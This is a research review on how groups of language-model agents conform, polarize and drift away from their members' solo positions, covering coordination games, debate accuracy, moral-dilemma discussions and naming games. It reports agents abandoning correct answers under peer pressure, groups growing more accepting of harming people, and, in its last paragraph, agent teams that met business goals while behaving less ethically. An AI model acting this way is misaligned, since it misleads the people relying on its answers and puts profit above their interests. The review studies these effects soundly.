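where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to +1. The number β, which they call the majority force, is a measure of how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent picks at random. Facing a 60–40 split, an agent with β = 0.5 picks the more popular option 55% of the time, so the lead shrinks as agents update. With β = 2 it does so 69% of the time and the lead grows. The boundary is at β = 1. Full agreement within a reasonable time takes more, roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 3.5 for a thousand agents.

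For most models, β falls as the group grows, so each has a group size beyond which its agents practically never reach full agreement. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

News reports slightly oversimplified the result. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, all ten models tended to follow the majority, but in the 2025 version of the preprint, GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the curve and leaned slightly against small majorities. The coordination time for a thousand GPT-4 Turbo agents came from a single run. The comparison with "Dunbar's number", the roughly 150 relationships a person can supposedly maintain, is also loose, because the agents had no relationships and only read a list. De Marzo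 told ScienceAlert, in *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

Researchers also dispute why large groups fail to agree. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the limit is perceptual. In its simulations, agents followed a 75% to 25% majority perfectly at every group size and lost track of majorities only when they were narrow and the list was long. De Marzo and colleagues had considered a similar explanation and reported that models did about equally well on simple counting tasks whatever the length of the list. But counting on request may differ from noticing a narrow lead while choosing, so the perceptual explanation seems plausible to me. If it is right, a larger β partly reflects better reading of the list.

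### When the majority opposes the model's leaning

An arbitrary choice gives an agent no reason to resist. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of real opinions, usually in groups of 50. They added a second number, h, for the model's prior leaning:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

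An agent with β = 2 and a mild leaning of h = 0.1 toward the first opinion picks that opinion 60% of the time in an evenly split group. If 90% of the group backs the second opinion, the agent picks the first only 6% of the time, less than the 10% who already hold it, so the minority shrinks and the second opinion keeps its majority. With a stronger leaning of h = 0.5, the agent picks the first opinion 23% of the time against the same majority, so the minority grows and the group eventually returns to the model's own view.

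Agents gave in to a majority on some topics but not on others. Groups running on Google's Gemma 3 27B favored "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split, but when 90% of agents started on the side of "biological sex classification", nearly all groups stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups always returned to renewables. For more than 60% of opinion pairs, a Gemma group could get stuck on the side opposite its own leaning. The same was true for 60% of pairs with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT.

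*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes this line of work as showing that models can adopt "unsafe values", which is too strong for most of it. The work counts a group as misaligned if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose when opinions start evenly split, and on a contested question like gender classification neither side is obviously unsafe. The researchers also set up the opposing majority themselves in these runs, and conformity then maintained it. This is still worrying, because testing each agent alone would not reveal the effect.

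### Correct answers lost in debate

So far the peers have given only answers, but in a debate they also give reasons, which ought to help the agent with the right answer. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested this in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* with groups of three agents using various combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each agent answered with its reasoning, read the others' responses and revised its own twice. The group's answer was the majority vote.

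Ten groups, each a different combination of agents, voted on three sets of questions before and after debating them. Accuracy fell after the debate in 21 of the 30 comparisons. On common-sense questions it fell for all ten groups, though sometimes by less than a point. The largest drop, from 40% to 28%, was on a general-knowledge test, in a group of one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents. But a group with one agent of each kind gained 5.6 points on the same test, and six of the ten groups improved on school mathematics.

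In Wynn and colleagues' study, agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and an agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed with it. This looks like conformity, but the study had no condition in which agents revised their answers without reading the others' replies. Some answers would have changed anyway because replies are sampled randomly, though random resampling would not lower a group's accuracy so consistently. It is unclear from this design whether agents changed their answers because they were outnumbered or because they read persuasive bad arguments.

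### What reduces conformity

A single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5% in Asch's 1951 experiment. One ally made little difference on average to the 12 models tested by Soffer and colleagues. Average conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%, and five models conformed more. The four largest models conformed slightly less with the first ally and approached zero as more joined. The two smallest stayed near 28% until the third ally and fell to 3.5% only with the fourth, when most of the seven peers gave the correct answer, so they seem to have been following the majority. When the wrong majority was labeled as the model's own group, a correct ally labeled as an outsider raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%.

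Asking the model to reason before answering worked better, halving conformity to 6.7% and removing most of the effects of group labels. When Weng and colleagues prompted models to double-check their answers, Llama3-70B's independence rate rose from 28.6% to 68.5%, but Qwen2-72B followed trusted peers into error more often, 45.0% of the time instead of 30.5%. Personas that encouraged independent thinking gave both models a gain of about 11 points. Wynn and colleagues found that telling agents they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not help.

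The best-supported remedy is to collect every agent's answer before any of them sees the others'. Voting improves accuracy only to the extent that the voters make different mistakes, and an agent that copies the majority adds a vote without adding evidence. Soffer and colleagues recommend this procedure but did not test it. The debate experiment is a partial test, since the vote taken before discussion beat the later one in those 21 comparisons. Recording early answers protects the group's vote but doesn't stop agents from changing their answers later, as agents in the debates did even though they could see their first answers.

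Conformity can help when peers are right. With six correct peers, Qwen2-72B fixed 56.1% of the questions it had got wrong alone. The prompt to double-check reduced this benefit as well as some of the harm from conformity.

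## Do like-minded agents become more extreme when they talk?

Agents often conform, but they do not reliably show group polarization. In the closest replication of a classic human experiment, their views ended roughly where they had started. In another study, pairs of agents moved away from a view they shared. GPT-4 agents did move to the extremes in a 2024 study, but the conditions made this easier.

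### Four agents repeat a French experiment

In Moscovici and Zavalloni's 1969 experiment, French students' opinions of de Gaulle and of Americans became more extreme after discussion. Liu and colleagues recreated the experiment with four agents running on the same model. The agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, a mean of +1.5. They discussed one question until they agreed, and then each gave its own rating. The team ran 24 configurations, combining three recent models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 26B) with different prompt wordings.

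The agents' mean moved by an average of −0.09, slightly toward neutral. The standard deviation among configurations was 0.56, which gives a standard error of about 0.11, so the result is compatible with no shift. It is hard to reconcile with a shift as large as that of the students, whose mean rating of de Gaulle rose by 0.28, more than three standard errors above the agents' result.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether each of five attitudes would make the group more extreme. In separate runs, they added a sentence expressing one of the attitudes to every agent's profile. Research on people suggested that four of the five would have this effect.

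| Attitude in the added sentence | Predicted effect | Change in the group's shift | Speaking turns per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.5 |
| Would rather speak its mind than land in the middle | Outward | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| Agrees more easily with an argument it hasn't heard before | Outward | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| Cares about the question | Outward | −0.08 | 3.8 |
| Sees the question as one of fact, not opinion | Outward | −0.03 | 2.8 |
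| Would rather not hold the group up | Inward | −0.23 | 2.3 |

Only the last sentence, an instruction to conform, had an effect distinguishable from zero. Telling agents to speak their minds made them talk two and a half times as much, but their ratings stayed near the middle. Long, outspoken discussion is therefore poor evidence that a group of agents has become more extreme.

### Did the design favor compromise?

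To some extent it did. The agent at 0 is neutral, so the group doesn't meet Gabbay's strict definition of like-minded, which requires all members to start on the same side. The agent at +3 cannot become more extreme. Also, when agents have to agree, the middle is the obvious choice. In 21 of the 24 runs, the group's final mean was between 1 and 2.

Many groups may also have moved without changing the average, because inward and outward shifts canceled out. If the agents answer in whole numbers, a group that would otherwise settle on 1.5 has to choose 1 or 2, a shift of half a point either way. Picking either with equal probability would give a standard deviation of 0.5, close to the 0.56 that Liu and colleagues observed.

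However, the French students also had to reach agreement, and they still moved away from the center. Liu and colleagues had tried two narrower sets of starting ratings in preliminary runs, and those groups did not polarize either. They kept the widest set because it left the most room for movement in both directions, although the agents in its first twelve runs had moved 0.58 points toward the center. The neutral member and the need to agree probably explain only part of the difference from the students.

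Agents may compromise more readily than people. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared human and agent groups on a card-selection task and found that the agents' choices followed those of their peers more closely. The discussions in the polarization experiment were also very short. If each speaking turn is one message, 2.5 turns among four agents means that some members agreed without speaking. But the groups that talked more did not polarize either, so a lack of discussion does not fully explain the result.

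### Agents that drift away from a shared view

An echo chamber is a setting in which agents hear mostly from those who already agree with them. In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026) simulated echo chambers of two agents. Both agents received the same strong opinion on one of eight American political topics, such as abortion or gun control, and exchanged 20 messages. The researchers ran 50 such conversations for almost every combination of nine models, eight topics and two political sides, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to play conservatives. Another model, Llama 3 70B, classified each message's position on a five-point scale.

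Agents that began as strong conservatives often wrote messages supporting the liberal position. The researchers had expected no change, since neither agent would hear an opposing view. When agents running on Mixtral discussed climate change, 92% of the conservative conversations drifted this way, and no liberal conversation drifted toward the conservative position. The figure was similar in larger conservative groups, at 96% with five agents and 86% with ten. For most models the drift began within a few messages, and it persisted when the prompt told agents to be very protective of their view.

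Every agent started at "strongly agree" and had no room to become more extreme, so this result cannot show that agents fail to polarize. It does show that agents often drift from their starting position even when their partner agrees with them. The direction of the drift fits the liberal leaning that other researchers have documented in many models.

There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. After each classified message, the program rewrote the agent's instructions to match the position the message seemed to express, so one moderate message or one classifier mistake could weaken the agent's assigned opinion for the rest of the conversation. The choice of classifier also affects how one-sided the drift looks. When Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the Mixtral conversations about climate change, it found drift in 93% of the conservative ones, about the same as before, but also in 30%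 of the liberal ones.

Coppolillo and colleagues also report that a questionnaire given to single agents mostly failed to reveal the bias. That comparison exaggerates the effect of conversation. The questionnaire score averages ten answers, while the conversation score uses the largest deviation in each conversation, so the conversation score would tend to be higher even if talking changed nothing. A better control would be an agent that writes ten messages on its topic with no partner. The models are also old. The paper first appeared in January 2025, and all nine models in the 2026 version date from 2024 or earlier.

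### GPT-4 agents that moved to the extremes

*Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024) is the clearest report of agents becoming more extreme, and one of the oldest. It used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from June 2023. A hundred agents discuss whether AI should have human rights. Twenty agents start at each of five positions, from −2 ("absolutely must give") to +2 ("absolutely must not give"), and each has a short reason for its view. In each of ten turns, every agent reads the opinions of five others and then states its own again.

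The program picks those five at random, but it favors agents on the reader's own side, particularly the more extreme ones. For a reader with a positive position sᵢ, the weight of another agent at sⱼ is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(sⱼ − sᵢ)))

where a larger α means a stronger echo chamber. Suppose the reader is at +1. With α = 0.5, an agent at +2 has a weight of 0.62 and an agent at −2 a weight of 0.18. With α = 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.05, so the reader rarely hears from the opposite extreme.

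The table shows where the hundred agents ended up in English, averaged over three trials.

| Model | Weaker echo chamber (α = 0.5) | Stronger echo chamber (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100 "better not to give" | 69 "better not to give", 31 "better to give" |
| GPT-4 | 99 "absolutely must not give", 1 "better not to give" | 55 "absolutely must not give", 45 "absolutely must give" |

Ohagi describes the groups in the last column as polarized, meaning that their opinions split. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* also reports such splits in networks of agents. With GPT-4, both camps started with equal numbers of mild and extreme members, and each also became more extreme. The two GPT-3.5 camps settled on mild positions, and the average distance from neutral fell from 1.2 to 1.0.

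A follow-up experiment gives better evidence of group polarization. Ohagi started 60 of the GPT-4 agents at "better to give" and 10 at each of the other positions. Even in the weaker echo chamber, the whole group moved to "absolutely must give". Agents using the same model had moved to the opposite extreme when they started evenly spread across the positions, so the model's prior leaning can't explain this shift, and the initial majority evidently mattered.

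Averaging can't explain the result either. With the weights above, an agent in that majority would at first hear an average opinion of about −0.8, slightly milder than its own −1. If agents only moved toward what they heard, the group would have ended near −1 or closer to neutral, but it ended at −2. This shift is close to group polarization in the strict sense, although 30 agents started neutral or on the other side.

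The finding comes from three trials per setting and depends on the language of the prompts. When GPT-4 agents were asked in English whether students with a master's degree should go on to a doctorate or get a job, most ended up split between the two extremes. When they were asked in Japanese, all of them ended up neutral at both strengths of the echo chamber.

Ohagi used GPT-3.5 to generate the agents' initial reasons, which were more emotional for more extreme positions. After one turn, the agents had replaced the emotional reasons with calm, polite ones, a change he attributes to ChatGPT's training. The GPT-4 agents still moved to the extremes, without the shared anger that often accompanies radicalization in people.

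### A bias toward the statement under discussion

Some groups of agents move in a consistent direction, largely regardless of their starting opinions. In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau and Pansanella (2025) had agents debate whether the ship of Theseus remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. This ancient puzzle has no accepted answer that a model could have learned. A fuller manuscript on the experiment, by Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, describes populations of 140 agents running on the small models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Agents meet in random pairs. One argues for its view, and the other accepts, rejects or ignores the argument and may move one step on a seven-point scale.

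Populations usually came to agree with whatever statement the researchers gave them. Mistral agents did so whether the statement was that the ship was the same or that it was different. Most Llama agents, however, ended up mildly disagreeing with the statement that the ship was different. Even when most agents strongly disagreed with the statement at first, opinions generally moved toward agreement, which is the reverse of group polarization.

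An early version of the manuscript attributed this partly to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its conversation partner. The published paper rejects that explanation because agents did not accept every argument equally. A Mistral agent moved toward its partner more than 60% of the time when the partner agreed with the statement more than the agent did, but as little as 20% of the time when the partner agreed less.

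This asymmetry can make opinions converge while their mean drifts upward. Suppose two agents at different points on the scale meet, and either is equally likely to be the listener. The one that agrees less with the statement moves up one point 60% of the time when it listens, and the other moves down one point 20% of the time when it listens. On average, each meeting narrows the gap between them by 0.4 points and raises their midpoint by 0.1. In a group that already leaned toward the statement, the upward drift would look like group polarization.

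Polarization is also hard to identify in debates with neutral agents, such as those Choi, Kim and colleagues studied in *An empirical study of group conformity in multi-agent systems* (2025). A neutral agent that takes a side after hearing the others may be conforming, but it has no initial leaning to exaggerate. Its shift can raise the group's average distance from neutral even if no agent that already had an opinion has become more extreme.

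### Why the results conflict

The table lists the main differences between the four experiments.

| Study | Agents | Starting opinions | Who hears whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 4 | Evenly spaced from neutral to one extreme | Everyone, until they agree | No clear shift |
| Coppolillo and colleagues | 2 (also 5 and 10) | All at the same extreme | Everyone | Drift away from the shared view |
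| Ohagi | 100 (also 10, 25 and 50) | Evenly spread, or 60% at one mild position | Five at a time, favoring more extreme allies | One shared position or two camps, often extreme |
| Cau and Pansanella | 140 | Evenly spread, at both extremes, or mostly at one | Random pairs | Usually toward agreement with the statement |

The starting opinions seem the most promising explanation. Based on their experiments with football bets, Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues proposed that a group shifts when members with similar views form a majority and the others join them. Ohagi's follow-up started with such a majority, but a group of four agents at 0, 1, 2 and 3 has none. Starting a group at +1, +1, +1 and +2 would test this easily, and would also remove the neutral member.

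Ohagi's method of choosing partners probably also causes some of the outward movement, because it exposes agents to more extreme allies by design, much as a recommendation algorithm might. When he reduced the population to ten agents, each still had to read the opinions of five others, so it could not avoid its opponents, and all the groups united on one position. Populations of 25 and 50 behaved like those of 100.

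Ohagi's results suggest that group size matters mainly because it determines whom an agent can avoid. Coppolillo and colleagues also found little difference between groups of two, five and ten agents. But these are narrow ranges, and other kinds of group behavior depend on size. In an article from City St George's, University of London, Professor Baronchelli argues that researchers need to test a range of group sizes because behavior can change qualitatively as groups grow.

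Forced agreement could explain the compromise in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, but it doesn't explain why agents that had no need to agree also did not reliably become more extreme in the studies by Coppolillo and by Cau.

Personas can keep agents' opinions from changing. When Ohagi told GPT-4 agents that they were stubborn and always thought they were right, their opinions after ten turns were almost the same as at the start. Telling them they were easily swayed made them follow others more closely but hardly changed the group's final opinions. The protective instruction in the echo-chamber study did not hold opinions in place, perhaps because it was weaker or because the program kept rewriting the agents' opinions.

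Ohagi's models are the oldest and those of Liu and colleagues the newest, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to conclude that newer models are more moderate. In Ohagi's comparison, the newer GPT-4 went to the extremes more often than GPT-3.5 on AI rights. Repeating his experiment with current models would help settle the question.

How extreme the agents become also depends on the topic. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026) had pairs of agents discuss twelve statements from every combination of five starting opinions. For most of the six models, the two agents' opinions moved toward a particular point for each topic, usually close to the model's prior leaning. That point was near the end of the scale on matters of scientific consensus, such as whether vaccinations are necessary,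 and closer to neutral on matters of taste, such as whether pizza is better than sushi.

Two agents that mildly support vaccination would therefore tend to become more extreme, and two that passionately prefer pizza would tend to become more moderate. Neither change requires the agents to reinforce each other's views. Models can also lean toward caution. *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025) found this leaning in agents deciding how much money to give a project. A researcher could easily mistake it for the shift toward caution that discussion produces in some human groups.

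### Do the human explanations fit?

Argument exchange, the best-supported explanation of group polarization in people, fits some of the evidence. It predicts little polarization among copies of one model, and Liu and colleagues found little. Of their five sentences, the one about unheard arguments also had the largest outward effect, at 0.19 points. The published figures imply a 90% interval from about −0.02 to 0.40, so a moderate effect remains possible. But the sentence only made agents more receptive to new arguments and did not give them any.

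Ohagi's agents did have different arguments, because he generated ten reasons for each position and distributed them at random. The agents combined what they read. GPT-4 agents, for example, merged separate worries about social conflict and job losses into a single list of risks. Arguments in the ship debates were often repetitive. Cau and colleagues reported in the early version that only about half of the statements Llama agents made to persuade others were unique, and that the share for Mistral fell to about 22% when the population began in two extreme camps. If agents polarize by exchanging arguments, so few new ones should produce little polarization.

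One of Ohagi's additional experiments is hard to reconcile with this account. He used the weaker echo chamber and showed GPT-4 agents only each other's positions, without the reasons. In two of three trials the agents split between the extremes, and in the other they all settled on "better not to give". Agents can therefore become more extreme without hearing new arguments, though three trials with different outcomes are weak evidence.

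This result fits better with social comparison theory, which holds that people try to stay slightly ahead of their group in the direction it admires. At the start of that experiment, an agent at +1 would have heard an average opinion of about +0.6, so agents that went on to +2 had moved past their peers rather than toward them. But a model might do this without anything like a wish for admiration, by treating several mild opinions on one side as strong evidence for that side, just as a juror might become certain after hearing several hesitant witnesses.

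Self-categorization theory holds that members move toward their group's typical position as they define it against a rival group. It remains largely untested here because none of these experiments gave agents a named group to belong to. GPT-4 agents still moved to the extremes, so a group label isn't necessary. In the main English runs on AI rights, they formed two extreme camps only in the stronger echo chamber, where they rarely heard from opponents. A theory based on contrast with rivals would more naturally predict the opposite. The pattern isn't consistent, though, since GPT-4 agents also split in the weaker echo chamber when they worked in Japanese, and in most trials when they saw no reasons. Agents also have little reason to defend a camp if they don't know they belong to it. Soffer and colleagues found that calling agents "Blue" or "Green" changed how far they followed their peers,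 so adding such labels to Ohagi's design would test the theory more fairly.

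## Can a group settle on a position that its members would not take alone?

Groups of agents sometimes settle on a position that the same model rejects, or has no preference for, when it answers alone. The clearest evidence comes from two experiments, one on moral dilemmas and one on the choice between two words. Neither experiment included the planted opposing majority used in tests of conformity. In both, some groups moved against their members' initial leaning, the reverse of group polarization.

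### Moral dilemmas, alone and in company

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander into its path. Approving of the push is utilitarian because it puts the total benefit above the rule against killing. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave dilemmas of this kind to six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. A model answering alone wrote an argument and then rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of one model discussed the dilemma for six rounds. They were told to seek a consensus and to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. Each agent ended every message with a rating and gave a final rating in private.

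The groups rated the harmful acts as more acceptable than the models did alone. Pooled over all models, the shift was 0.31 in log-odds, so the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale rose by a factor of about 1.4 (e^0.31). For personal dilemmas, in which someone harms the victim directly, the shift was 0.594, a factor of about 1.8. With a shift of that size, a model that rated acts 5 or higher 30% of the time when alone would do so about 44% of the time in a group. Ratings did not change significantly for impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that diverts the trolley. Pairs and groups of three did not differ reliably.

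Among the models, the shift was largest for Gemma 3, at 1.65 (a factor of about 5), and smallest for GPT-4.1, at 0.57. The shift for GPT-4.1 was significant only in groups of three.

When they answered alone, the models disapproved of personal harm. Their mean ratings ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, below the neutral rating of 4. In groups they became more accepting of the harm, whereas polarization would have made them condemn it more strongly.

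In one conversation that Keshmirian and colleagues reproduce in full, the agents move from disapproval to approval. In an occupied country, a doctor who performs fatal experiments tells a parent to hand over one of two children, or he will take both. The first agent rates handing one over at 2 and the second at 3. The ratings then climb to 4, 5 and finally 6, and in private one agent goes to 7. Neither agent argues for a lower rating. Early on, they point out that the parent is acting under duress, which is a good argument. Later the second agent calls the choice an act of "moral resilience", and both agents repeat the phrase in every later message. The second agent also suggests several times that their ratings may underestimate the complexity of the situation, although complexity is not in itself a reason to approve.

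### How firm is the shift?

The experiment has no control in which a lone agent writes six messages, so longer reflection or repetition could explain some of the shift. Lone agents and groups also received differently worded instructions, and wording can greatly affect a model's answers. For example, in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) reexamined a report that GPT-4o rarely gives utilitarian answers to the trolley problem. The model had mostly been refusing to answer when asked "Should I...?" When he asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models he tested tended to give utilitarian answers.

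Whether agents answer simultaneously or in turn may also matter. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's verdicts, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of disputes, compared with 28% to 41% for the other two models. But when the models answered one after another, GPT-4.1 was among the most easily swayed. The agents in the trolley experiment also took turns, so they might have shifted differently if they had answered simultaneously.

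The result also depends on the set of dilemmas. On another set about harmful actions, only Qwen3 and QwQ became significantly more accepting in groups, and Qwen2.5 became less accepting. On dilemmas based on historical events, the pooled shift was 2.12, much larger than on the standard ones. These results support the conclusion that discussion often makes these models more willing to accept direct harm, but not that it does so for every kind of moral question.

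### Consequences, norms and inaction

A group may approve of the push because it cares more about the five people, because it cares less about the rule against killing, or because it is less reluctant to act at all. Responses to an ordinary trolley problem can't show which reason applies. The CNI questionnaire, which the psychologist Bertram Gawronski helped develop, separates the three by using four versions of each dilemma. The versions differ in whether acting leads to a better outcome than not acting, and in whether a moral norm requires or forbids acting.

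The model behind the questionnaire has three parameters. With probability C, a person's answer follows the consequences. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action otherwise. In the trolley problem, acting has the better outcome but breaks the norm, so the probability of choosing to act is

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

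The table shows the probability that an invented person acts, first with C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.5, and then with one parameter changed at a time.

| Better outcome | Norm calls for | At the start | C rises to 0.5 | N falls to 0 | I falls to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Acting | 79% | 85% | 65% | 92% |
| Acting | Not acting (trolley problem) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 64% |
| Not acting | Acting | 49% | 35% | 35% | 62% |
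| Not acting | Not acting | 21% | 15% | 35% | 34% |

All three changes have almost the same effect on the trolley problem, but their effects differ in the other versions. When acting breaks a norm and does more harm than good, someone who cares more about consequences becomes less willing to act, while someone who has stopped caring about norms becomes more willing.

Human groups seem to judge moral dilemmas differently from individuals because they are more sensitive to consequences. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* found this greater sensitivity in groups, but found them no less sensitive to norms and no less averse to action than individuals.

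It is harder to say what changed in the models, partly because the paper is inconsistent. The abstract says that the models' shift, unlike the human one, came from weaker norms or greater impartiality. The results section says that the pooled pattern resembles the human one, because approval rose significantly only when both the outcome and the norm favored acting. A higher C could explain this rise, but so could a lower I, as the first row of the table shows. A higher C should also have reduced approval in the last row, but the pooled results show no significant drop there.

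GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting of a harmful act only in dilemmas like the trolley problem, where the act brings the greater benefit. Llama 3.3 groups also became much more accepting in these dilemmas, but they became more favorable to decisions with the worst overall outcomes too, which greater concern for consequences can't explain. The cause therefore seems to vary between models, and at least in Llama it differs from the cause in human groups.

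Keshmirian and colleagues also used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which separately measures instrumental harm (the belief that it can be right to hurt an innocent person to help others) and impartial beneficence (equal concern for everyone, including strangers). Agreement with instrumental harm rose in groups for five of the six models. The text also reports a pooled rise in impartial beneficence, but most of the estimates for individual models show a decrease, so the claim that groups became more impartial needs checking.

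### Is this a step toward zealotry?

The shift looks mostly like a change in moral weighting rather than zealotry. Many philosophers would sacrifice one person to save five but would change their minds if the sacrifice saved nobody, whereas a zealot is less responsive to consequences. If groups of models had shifted for the same reason as groups of people, that would, if anything, be evidence against zealotry. The agents had no cause to defend and no rival group, and they gave up nothing by approving of the sacrifice.

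However, the shift does involve moral neutralization, or finding justifications for wrongdoing, which was the strongest predictor of people's radical intentions in the survey of forty countries. Agents that discuss a dilemma for six rounds produce many justifications, and the rise in instrumental harm suggests that these can affect general principles as well as single verdicts. In the wartime conversation, most of the justification is reasonable, since both children would die if the agents refused. The same readiness to find excuses would be more worrying in a group committed to a cause.

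Anger does not seem to play a part. One text classifier labeled 39% of the arguments written alone as disgust, but only 19% of those written in groups, and the neutral share rose from 37% to 51%. A second classifier labeled 12% of the arguments written alone as approval, and 33% of those written in groups. These labels describe wording, not feelings. But disgust may help restrain people from doing harm, so a discussion that removes it from the text could make harm easier to accept without making anyone angry.

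A better test would give the group a cause and then reduce the benefit of the harmful act step by step until it helped nobody. If the group still approved of the act, that would look much more like zealotry. The Llama groups' approval of bad outcomes comes closest to a warning sign, but they may only have become more approving in general.

### A game about words

Agents don't need arguments to end up somewhere unexpected. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied the naming game, a standard model of how a population can arrive at a shared word without a leader. All agents in a population run on the same model and choose between two words, such as "her" and "his". The game works as follows:

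1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent reads the rules and a record of its last five encounters, with its own word, its partner's word and the points it earned.
3. Both choose a word at the same time. If the words match, each agent gains 100 points, and otherwise each loses 50.
4. Each agent sees the other's choice and adds the encounter to its memory, and the oldest one drops out once the memory is full.
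5. The program picks another pair, and continues until at least 98% of recent encounters are matches or a time limit runs out.

The agents see only their own encounters. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, notes in its summary of the work that nobody tells the agents they are in a group.

Flint and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven word pairs, chosen because models tend to be biased about them. They compared the word a model tends to choose when its memory is empty with the word that populations of 24 agents settled on across 1,000 runs.

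Interaction sometimes amplified a leaning. GPT-4o and Llama agents initially leaned toward "Mexican" over "American", and their populations settled on "Mexican" more often than this leaning alone would suggest. In other cases interaction created a leaning, and agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" usually settled on "African". It could also reverse a leaning, as when agents that initially preferred "straight" to "gay" settled on "gay".

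Amplification is the easiest of the three effects to explain. If one word is slightly more common, agents encounter it more often, it takes up more of their memories, and they choose it even more often. Older mathematical versions of the game, in which each agent has a fixed bias, also produce amplification but not the other two effects.

A group of language models can settle on a position its members would not take alone because each model's preference depends on what is in its memory. Suppose a model chooses "straight" over "gay" 55% of the time with an empty memory, but only 45% of the time after encounters in which both words did equally well. The preference for "straight" applies only to an agent's first choice, after which the preference for "gay" applies for as long as the agent's experience is mixed. A large population will therefore tend to drift toward "gay", even though each agent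 initially favors "straight". In a small group, a chance early lead for "straight" may decide the outcome before the later preference has much effect. This fits the finding that Llama populations reversed their preference on this pair only with six or more agents.

### How many agents does it take?

The outcome was more predictable in larger populations. With three GPT-4o agents, "African" won 59.9% of the runs, not far from the 50% expected by chance. It won 72.0% with ten agents, 98.1% with a hundred and nearly all with a thousand. Early chance matters less in a large population because random differences between agents cancel out, so a small but consistent bias toward one word decides the outcome.

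The population size at which the result became certain varied widely. Two agents were enough for Llama on "short" and "tall", while QwQ needed about ten thousand on "Black" and "White". QwQ and Phi-4 populations settled on "her" and the other two models' populations on "his", although all four models started with nearly the same preference. In a few cases, large populations never agreed, as with Llama on "old" and "young".

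In the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, very large groups failed to agree, but each agent had to read a list of everyone's choices. Here each agent remembers only five encounters, regardless of the population's size.

The paper uses "collective misalignment" to mean only that the group's choice differs from what its members preferred at the start, and a preference for "her" over "his" is very different from a political conviction. Flint and colleagues also ran a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Populations still developed new preferences, which grew stronger with population size, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in this version.

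### Later tests, some with newer models

Later studies of the naming game support parts of this account. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) also found that chance matters less in larger populations and when agents can exchange more information. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that two of the twelve models it tested never formed a convention. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models of different strengths from seven families and found that the stronger model's word prevailed. An agent in a mixed population may therefore adopt a preference from another model. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) notes that any choice of wording in the prompt can bias the agents.

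The evidence on newer models and moral questions comes mainly from teams of agents doing business tasks. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on twelve such tasks, in which profit conflicted with ethics. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 met the business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically. On consulting proposals, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale, or 2.27 points higher with refusals excluded. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed on most of the tasks but not on a news recommender, and the GPT models tested showed no consistent gap.

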